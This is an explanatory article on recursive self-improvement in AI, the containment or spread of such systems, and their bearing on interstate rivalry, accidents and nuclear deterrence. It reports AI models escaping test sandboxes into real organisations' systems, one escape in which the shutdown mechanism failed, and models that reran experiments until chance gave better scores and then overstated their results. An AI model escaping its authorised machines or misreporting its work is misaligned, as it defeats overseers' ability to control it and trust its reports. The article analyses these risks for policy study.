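# Containment or spread of self-improving AI: effects on international rivalry and accident risk

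## What are self-improvement, containment and spread?

A self-improving AI does a large share of the research and engineering that produces its more capable successors. Researchers also call this process recursive self-improvement. Such a system may be contained, meaning that it stays with the laboratory or government that built it. It may also spread, because others copy, steal or rebuild it, or because it runs on computers without their owners' consent. Either outcome could raise the risk of conflict between states or of a serious accident. People who disagree about which outcome is worse often mean different things by "control".

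The classic statement of the idea comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations leave out this condition, which Scribner (2026) restores in *What "RSI" means*.

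Good's argument gives a reason to expect better and better designers, but it doesn't establish how fast they would arrive. If every doubling of capability takes a year, growth is exponential. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole series takes two years, at which point capability would in theory be infinite. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, call this accelerating growth hyperbolic and point out that in finite systems some limit usually slows it long before infinity, so the curve flattens into an S. Where it would flatten for AI research is unknown. In practical terms, an intelligence explosion is the period before the curve flattens, when each gain makes the next come faster.

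### What today's systems improve

The term "self-improvement" now covers several processes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a 2026 survey, applies it to models that revise an answer before giving it, models that train on data they have generated, agents that rewrite their own software, and systems that carry out AI research. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. For AI research, it is probably best defined as the people, chips, programs and current model that together produce the next model.

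Automation has gone furthest in coding. By May 2026, the AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the codebase of its American maker, Anthropic, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Some of this work directly concerns training. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version that still passes the same checks. Claude rewrites the program, runs it, times it and tries again.

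Experiments are slightly further behind. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another, but people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

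Models also help make the training data for their successors. A model can spend extra computing time on a hard problem, and developers can train the next model on the best results so that it reaches the same answers with less computation. Genewein and colleagues explain that the game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go in much this way. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that self-training works for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but degrades where it cannot.

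*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes three feedback loops, in software, in the quality of AI chips and in the capacity to manufacture them. Chips are the slowest part of self-improvement. AI tools already help engineers design circuits, but a factory still has to make the chips.

None of this amounts to Good's machine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes three claims: that AI can assist AI research, that better AI assists it more, and that the process can become autonomous enough to sustain itself. There is good evidence for the first claim and growing evidence for the second. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that AI led about 26% of its research and development work and collaborated on 90%, though how much this speeds up research is disputed. Nobody has yet demonstrated the third claim.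 *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) draws a related distinction. An agent that speeds up a training run has improved a product, whereas recursion requires an agent to improve the research process itself, so that every later search for improvements also goes better.

The disagreement is largely about judgement. Anthropic accepts that people are still better than AI at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Salvaggio doubts that AI will gain this skill through progress on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. Anthropic replies that AI mostly advances when researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and seldom through flashes of genius, and that Claude does this routine work well. Both may be right, because a system without good judgement could still do most of the labour, and the definition of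 self-improving AI requires only that it do a large share.

### Weights, computing power and agents

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights until the model's output improves. Anyone who has the file and enough computers can run the model.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The main stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Copying the resulting file costs almost nothing by comparison, which makes theft attractive and secure storage important.

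Computing power, or "compute", limits how many copies of a trained model someone can run. A thief who has the weights but few chips can run only a few. Large data centres make it possible to run very many copies, as well as the experiments that lead to the next model. If people ever stopped taking part in AI research altogether, Anthropic expects that the supply of compute would largely determine its pace.

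An AI agent is a model that software has connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Weights do nothing while they are stored on a disk, but a running agent can send messages, change files, start programs and, with the necessary access, start more copies of itself. Developers therefore test agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment that may have no internet connection.

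### How many holders, and on whose machines?

A holder is any state, company or group that can run and direct such a system. The number of holders is a separate question from whether the running systems stay on the machines they have permission to use.

Diffusion is growth in the number of actors that have a capability. A developer may publish a model's weights for anyone to download (an "open-weight" model), a spy may steal them, or a competitor may develop the same capability independently. Developers can also use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires much of the other's ability. Because distillation requires an existing model to learn from, it helps followers catch up but cannot by itself advance the frontier.

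Escape occurs when a running AI system acts, or copies itself, on machines it is not authorised to use. A system can escape without any motive to do so, for example because someone configured its sandbox badly.

Spread covers both diffusion and escape. Containment requires both the capability and the running system to stay with the people and on the machines that a responsible body has authorised. Diffusion and escape can each happen with or without the other, which gives four situations.

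| | Running systems stay on authorised machines | A running system has escaped |
|---|---|---|
| **One holder** | A company's staff use an unreleased model on the company's own servers | That company's model gets out of a test and into strangers' computers |
| **Many holders** | Many firms download an open-weight model, and each runs it on its own servers | An agent built on that open-weight model copies itself onto computers it has broken into |

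Anthropic's Mythos Preview began in the top left corner, since the company's staff had the model before outsiders did. But Bengio and colleagues observe that outsiders know very little about the systems companies use only internally, so a laboratory that believes it alone has a capability may be wrong.

In 2026 there were real cases of a system escaping while its model still had only one holder. In one, Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, Claude models reached the real systems of three organisations during tests that should have been isolated. Anthropic still had the weights and no rival gained a model, but the running systems were in places where nobody had authorised them to be.

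Open-weight AI ordinarily has many holders and contained systems. When a bank downloads a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and runs it in its own data centre, the capability has diffused but no system has escaped. The bottom right corner, with many holders and escaped systems, is the hardest to reverse. If someone who downloaded such a model turned it into an agent that installed copies of itself on hijacked servers, defenders could clean every server they found, but the original file would remain available to anyone who wanted to try again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of released weights as spreading "internationally and irreversibly", with safeguards that users can remove fairly easily.

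The remedies therefore differ. Protecting the weights better does not restrict an agent that has too much network access, and even the best sandbox will not stop a foreign laboratory from training an equally capable model.

### Who is in control?

The holders, whether few or many, may be companies or states. A company that controls a model keeps the weights, decides who may use it and can switch it off. A state can gain control by building a system itself. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed this in 2024 when it called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A state can also leave the weights with the company and give it orders.

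Something like this happened in June 2026, when a US export order shut down versions of Anthropic's Mythos and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Dragos and Cisco, kept theirs. Anthropic had built the model and chosen its users, and the US government overrode part of that choice. Other governments will conclude that a private American lead is also, at least potentially, a lead for the American state. The order's uneven reach also suggests that a government can have authority over a technology without firmly controlling it.

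Keeping a system secret likewise doesn't mean it is under control. Secrecy limits who knows about the system, whereas control depends on what the system can reach and whether anyone would notice if it went wrong. Anthropic did not start reviewing the records of its cybersecurity tests until 23 July 2026, two days after its competitor OpenAI disclosed break-ins by its own models. Anthropic's review found intrusions by Claude. Secrecy can even weaken control, because it excludes outsiders who might have spotted a mistake.

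A developer can make a model widely available and still supervise its use closely. Mboizi (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits*, reported that in August 2026 Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to the security teams of more companies, with safeguards and compulsory human review. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system for business customers that pairs automated monitoring for misuse with a policy of retaining none of their data. Such supervision is possible because customers use a service that the developer can withdraw, so adding customers does not add holders of the weights. Publishing the weights would make those customers holders, and the developer could no longer monitor them or cut them off.

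### Three kinds of risk

Rivalry risk is the chance that competition over AI leads to sabotage, armed conflict or war between states. Accident risk is the chance of serious harm that no holder intended. It includes loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Misuse is serious harm that a holder intends, such as an attack on infrastructure.

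The same physical event can fall under any of these headings. If an AI agent shuts down a power station, the cause may be a criminal group that told it to, which is misuse, or a badly specified maintenance task, which is an accident. It may also be a government trying to slow a competitor's data centres, which is both misuse and rivalry. The victims may be unable to tell which it was, and this is one way an accident can start a conflict. Suppose an agent under test in California gets out of its sandbox and disables the computers of a Chinese port. Investigators in Beijing trace the traffic to a leading American laboratory. The US government says that a test went wrong, but it would say the same if the attack had been deliberate. Rendall and colleagues warn that miscalculation is especially likely when leaders must decide under time pressure. China could retaliate against American networks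 before anyone had established the facts.

Rivalry can also cause an accident more directly. For example, a laboratory might hear that a foreign competitor is weeks away from a stronger model. Its managers might then cut a month of safety tests to four days and use their newest system to help train its successor, missing a fault that the skipped tests would have revealed. Competition that gradually weakens precautions is known as a race to the bottom. With self-improving AI, the damage may outlast the model that first had the fault. Scribner notes research in which unwanted traits passed from one model to another through training data.

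## How large a lead could self-improvement give?

Containment matters more the further ahead the leading system is. If the lead is two months, a rival that steals the system's weights gains only two months, which it could also make up by waiting. Stealing the weights of a system five years ahead could change which state is stronger. Accidents would also do more damage with a lead that long, because nobody else would have a system good enough to help stop one that had gone wrong.

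### One project or a whole economy?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how large a lead self-improvement could give in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Both expected thinking machines to bring much faster growth, but they disagreed about how widely it would be spread. Yudkowsky thought that a single project, perhaps a small one, could go from unimpressive to unstoppable before anyone else caught up. He pointed out that people never used their brains to redesign the brains evolution had given them, whereas an AI that improved its own design would also get better at making further improvements. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, where each fission caused on average 1.0006 further fissions. That was enough to double the reaction every couple of minutes, but the reaction would have died out if the average had been slightly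 below 1.

Hanson replied that innovation rarely works this way. Most progress comes from many small improvements, which different groups make and then sell, publish or copy, and a firm that tried to do everything itself would fall behind firms that traded. He also estimated that the world economy doubled about every thousand years under farming and about every fifteen years under industry, yet no single farm or factory took over the world during these earlier accelerations. He thought the next acceleration might shorten the doubling time to weeks or months, but that a whole economy would share in it.

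Later developments give some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Leading AI systems are expensive to build and need chips from a long international supply chain, which is much closer to Hanson's picture than to a small team in a basement. But a laboratory that uses AI to speed up its research keeps many of the results to itself and applies them first to its own next model, as Yudkowsky expected.

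The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard case for concentration in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that whether a project gains a decisive lead, one large enough to overpower all its rivals, depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it and how far behind the nearest competitor is. If the transition takes days and the competitor is months behind, the leader finishes before the competitor has started. If it takes decades, the competitor has time to copy, buy or reinvent what the leader has. A transition of months or years could lead to either outcome.

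The fastest of these cases, a transition within minutes, hours or days, now looks hard to defend. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider it very unlikely because training a leading model takes about three months and computing power is limited. That leaves Bostrom's middle case, in which the outcome depends on how much AI speeds up research and how quickly the gains spread to others.

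A leader would also have to use its advantage to take over the world. The United States did not do so during its nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. Bostrom argued that caution, uncertainty and internal politics hold human governments back but might not hold back an AI pursuing its own goals, which makes his argument as much about accidents as about rivalry.

### When does progress speed itself up?

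Suppose AI does all the research at a laboratory and the number of chips stays fixed. Better software then lets the same chips do more research. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

Let *r* be the number of times software performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 1, twice the effort produces software that does research twice as fast, which is just enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

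The size of *r* also determines how sharply the pace changes. Each doubling of performance takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but the improved software does that research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the previous one. The table shows the results for a laboratory whose first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for the fifth doubling |
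|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 64 years |
| 1 | The same | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 7.6 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 1.6 months |

The values are based on published estimates. Davidson and a co-author, Tom Houlden, put *r* at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and the research group Epoch AI found values between 0.8 and 3.5 in several areas of AI. On this basis, Davidson and colleagues give roughly even odds that software improvements alone could keep progress accelerating, setting aside regulation, war and other human obstacles. Such data can support little more than even odds, because the range includes both a process that stalls almost at once and one that soon doubles performance every few weeks.

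The doubling time of 1.6 months in the bottom row of the table is shorter than the time anyone currently needs to train a leading model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) addresses this practical problem. Economists often describe growth with the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kAᵖ*, in which the rate at which capability *A* rises depends on its present level. Under the assumptions above, the exponent *p* equals 2 − 1/*r*, so it exceeds 1 exactly when *r* does. When *p* is greater than 1, the equation predicts that capability will reach infinity in a finite time.

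Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, improvement comes in rounds, with each AI helping to build its successor. He calls the length of a round the generation time. If each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a finite time. If rounds instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, and capability never becomes infinite, however much each round adds. If every round takes at least three months, a laboratory can complete at most four a year.

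The time a round of self-improvement takes depends on what is being improved. An agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, developing a better way to train models takes months, and building a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades. The quickest rounds affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements soon unless the rest changes too. He finds it plausible that growth would start at its human pace, speed up as AI took over the work, continue exponentially at a steady and much faster rate, and finally level off.

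Ord also warns that nobody could confirm or rule out an explosion from a short run of data. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but capability could keep growing in this pattern forever without reaching infinity. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the rounds were getting shorter.

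A large lead is still possible. Even without an intelligence explosion, a steady tenfold speed-up would produce ten years of human-paced progress every year.

### Harder ideas and scarce chips

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion altogether in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025). He argues that ideas become harder to find. For example, keeping the density of computer chips doubling every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Rendall and colleagues include his paper among what may be the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion.

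This rules out steady exponential progress from a constant number of researchers, but it doesn't show that *r* is below 1. An 18-fold increase in researchers is slightly more than four doublings, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same roughly four decades. Output therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. Davidson and colleagues report a similar figure for computing power per dollar. They add that the number would be lower if it counted only the thinking and not the equipment, and that it will fall as chips approach their physical limits.

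Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear growth in performance. In chess, a standard example, programs have gained rating points at a roughly steady rate while their computers improved exponentially. But as Ord points out about similar claims, chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so the same record could equally be called exponential improvement. The lack of an agreed unit of intelligence is also a problem for predictions of rapid improvement, because nobody can say how much more capable a system would be if its software became a million times more efficient. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would give today's kinds of AI good judgement in areas where no computer can check the answer.

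Bottlenecks are a more serious obstacle to a long lead. AI researchers need to run experiments, which require chips. If a quarter of a project's time goes on experiments that nobody can shorten, the project would finish only four times as fast even if AI did all the other work instantly. A tenfold speed-up requires such delays to take up no more than a tenth of the time. Researchers may be able to learn more from smaller experiments, but they would have to do so in nearly every part of their work.

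A laboratory could also overcome the shortage by having AI improve the chips and then the factories that make them, but each step takes longer and involves more countries. Davidson and colleagues compare an intelligence explosion driven by software alone with two that also involve improving hardware. They measure the room for growth in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.

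| What AI automates | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute | Who would have power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI software research | Months to train a model | About 50% | 10¹²-fold | Owners of existing chips and algorithms, mostly in the US |
| Software and chip research | Many months to produce new chips | About 75% | 10¹⁸-fold | The US, with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
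| Software, chip research and chip production | Years to build factories | About 90% | 10²³-fold | Many countries, including China and the Gulf states |

The percentages are rough judgements, but their pattern matters for the argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Software can improve fastest and needs the fewest partners, so an explosion in software alone could leave one country, or even one company, far ahead. If further progress needs new factories, the gains spread across suppliers and allies, and a country that builds quickly has an advantage. Both could happen in turn. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software efficiency quickly rises a thousandfold, then its growth slows and further progress depends on the slower-growing chip industry. Rivals could use the slowdown to catch up, so the leader's greatest advantage might last only a year or two.

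### From speed to lead

Self-improving AI can widen a leader's lead in capability without lengthening its lead in time. Suppose a follower is six months behind when AI begins to multiply the leader's pace by *s*. Six months later, the follower reaches the point where the leader's acceleration began. It is still six months behind, but the leader has moved *s* times as fast during those months, so the leader is now ahead by as much progress as would once have taken 6*s* months.

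If the follower then speeds up by the same factor, the capability gap stays at 6*s* months of progress at the old pace. The gap widens if the leader is still accelerating and shrinks if the follower can copy the leader's advances. A follower that reproduces each advance within two months is never more than 2*s* months of old-pace progress behind.

| Leader's pace (*s*) | Gap if the follower works alone | Gap if it copies within two months |
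|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months of old-pace progress | 4 months |
| 3 times | 18 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 60 months | 20 months |

At twice the old pace, a follower that can copy within two months ends up closer to the leader than it was before. Even at ten times the old pace, copying cuts a five-year lead to less than two years. The follower still needs enough chips to use what it copies.

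Davidson and colleagues estimate that effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, and that a thousandfold increase produced a jump like the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4. A lead equal to twelve months of progress at the old pace would therefore be about a third of such a jump, and a lead of sixty months would be more than one and a half jumps. The smaller lead would win customers, while the larger might give a state a serious military advantage if it could turn the software into weapons in time.

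The higher speeds in the table come from forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson estimated in March 2025 that an AI feedback loop would most likely compress three years of progress into one, and might compress ten.

### How much has research sped up?

The most detailed measurement at a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic invited in researchers from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, although the companies give it access and let it use their models for free.

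According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews with employees.

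Outsiders can see only part of the evidence, an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added models from other developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

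METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone is multiplying Anthropic's pace by 1.7 or 1.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

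Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible reason, and it is also a form of containment, because the facts that would let outsiders judge the size of Anthropic's lead might also help them reduce it. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capability.

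A company's published estimates can differ from its private beliefs. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

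Rival governments would find all this even harder to judge. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single step up, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He explains that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. A state that relied on public information could therefore underestimate a competitor's lead, or assume the worst because it knew it could not see everything.

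METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design avoids the problem of comparing different projects in different years. But it was a small pilot with a single task that had an obvious score, so the result may not carry over to deciding what to investigate.

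Epoch AI tested something closer to complete research, as Owen and Bye report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper they had not seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. Sol's figure rises to 35% on a more generous count, but its technique slowed training, and the parts that worked seem to have come from earlier techniques.

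Both models also reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and then overstated the results. Newer models that probably knew the paper did better but still failed to match it, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as having them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the related criticism that most benchmarks test narrow tasks where a computer can check success.

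METR's and Epoch's results are compatible because AI can double a laboratory's pace by writing code and running experiments for people who decide what to try, even if it cannot yet manage a project alone. But the condition on *r* applies to a laboratory where AI does all the research. Epoch's test suggests that no laboratory had reached that stage in October 2026, so the present doubling of pace is weak evidence about whether progress would keep accelerating once one did.

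The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that to happen soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. The term means roughly an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

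The forecast moved quickly after August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Even the most bullish member of the group then gave at most a 50% chance of such a researcher before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate, which by the group's calculation put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's own scenario of rapid progress.

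The new forecast depends on METR being right and the trend continuing, so it does not independently confirm that research is accelerating. The forecasters also say that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had gone at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. That is a respectable record for such specific predictions, but a similar error now would delay the superhuman researcher from 2027 to 2028 or later and give followers more time.

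### Would a large lead cancel nuclear deterrence?

A lead in software becomes decisive only if its holder can overpower other states, some of which have nuclear weapons. Deterrence works because a country attacked by surprise can still retaliate with the missiles that survive. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or design a missile defence that stops every missile. A state with such abilities might attack first and expect to escape retaliation.

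The political scientist James Fearon doubts this in *One does not simply dismiss the nuclear revolution* (2025). As Rendall and colleagues summarise his position, the other side could respond with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Fearon adds that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. A laboratory might design a better sensor overnight, but somebody has to build thousands of them and place them across an ocean. The other side would be watching in the meantime, and perhaps adding decoys, moving its launchers or building more warheads.

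The attacker also needs to be almost perfect. If the target country can still launch 200 warheads and the attacker's defences stop 99% of them, two get through and could destroy two cities. The attacker would have only one chance and could never fully rehearse it. On this view, even five years of extra software progress would not be enough unless the leader also had years to build.

Fearon's argument is most convincing where the leader has to find and destroy physical weapons, and weaker if an attacker can stop the order to launch. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI could create new threats to command and control, the communications through which a government directs its forces. An attack on software needs far less manufacturing than a missile shield. A nuclear state could respond by keeping simpler, separate channels for its launch orders, but it would have to know that the old ones had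 become unsafe. Most states have no nuclear weapons and would lack this deterrent unless an ally extended its own to them.

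## Who holds the leading systems, and how do others catch up?

At the end of 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest publicly available AI systems, and the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased models. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner also counts Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the developers of frontier models. No government has publicly shown a model of its own that matches theirs. States therefore influence the leading systems mostly through the companies that own them, by buying their services, restricting their customers or controlling their supply of chips.

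### Models kept inside the laboratory

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from general release. The model could find more than ten thousand weaknesses in software on supposedly secure networks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The same article cites a report that, while the general public lacked access, about six Anthropic engineers were working on offensive cyber operations with the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence.

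In June Anthropic released Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. For about two months before that, the company's staff and a few chosen partners had a capability that the public could not use. A self-improving AI would do much of its work during such an interval, because a laboratory can use a model to develop its successor without releasing it.

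OpenAI has twice slowed its own training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, attributes the first slowdown to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

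On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment, and the mechanism for shutting it down failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Under the new rules in its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, frontier training runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company's strongest models continually test the containment, and staff review each model before it moves from research to internal use and again before release.

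OpenAI also wants written safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company concedes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it cannot yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

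OpenAI wrote these rules for itself and can change them. The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, which is short compared with a lead of several months over Chinese competitors but may be a good part of a lead over Anthropic. A longer pause would use up more of OpenAI's lead, and its rivals have no obligation to pause at the same time.

### How much say does the US government have?

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a marked change from his administration's earlier hands-off policy (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Under the order, the director of the NSA uses a classified test of cyber capability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it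 plans to release the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. Participation is voluntary, and under Section 3(c) nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department issued the export order that ended ENISA's access to Mythos. It required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos and Fable, and the company withdrew the models from the public, perhaps because an online service cannot easily check its users' nationality. By August Anthropic was widening access to Mythos 5 again. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June, but at the government's request it limited the model to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress quotes.

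Conner concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in all but name. He made the case again in October in the legal publication *Lawfare*, noting in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) that the administration has still not published the framework it completed in August. Outsiders do not know which models it covers, who has read it or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The secrecy favours large companies because the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

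On the political right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes the same diagnosis, calling the June order an involuntary system of prior approval in practice. But Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require permits unless an existing or new statute authorized it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The government has so far avoided a court test. It used export powers against Anthropic and made a request to OpenAI, and a company that grants a request has nothing to challenge in court.

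For self-improving AI, the system has two gaps. The classified test measures cyber capability, so a model that is excellent at AI research but ordinary at hacking might never be covered. The 30 days of access also come before a release, but the most important model may be one that a laboratory uses only for its own research. Developers can consult officials about models still under development, but they don't have to. More hopefully, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a government test of dangerous capability is what a compulsory system would need. Officials could extend the current test to cover research ability.

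In September the emphasis moved back to the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only a start. An executive order of the same day replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order does not change the government's powers over the models.

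The United States thus has considerable control over AI systems when they are released, but little before then. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on release and export could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad.

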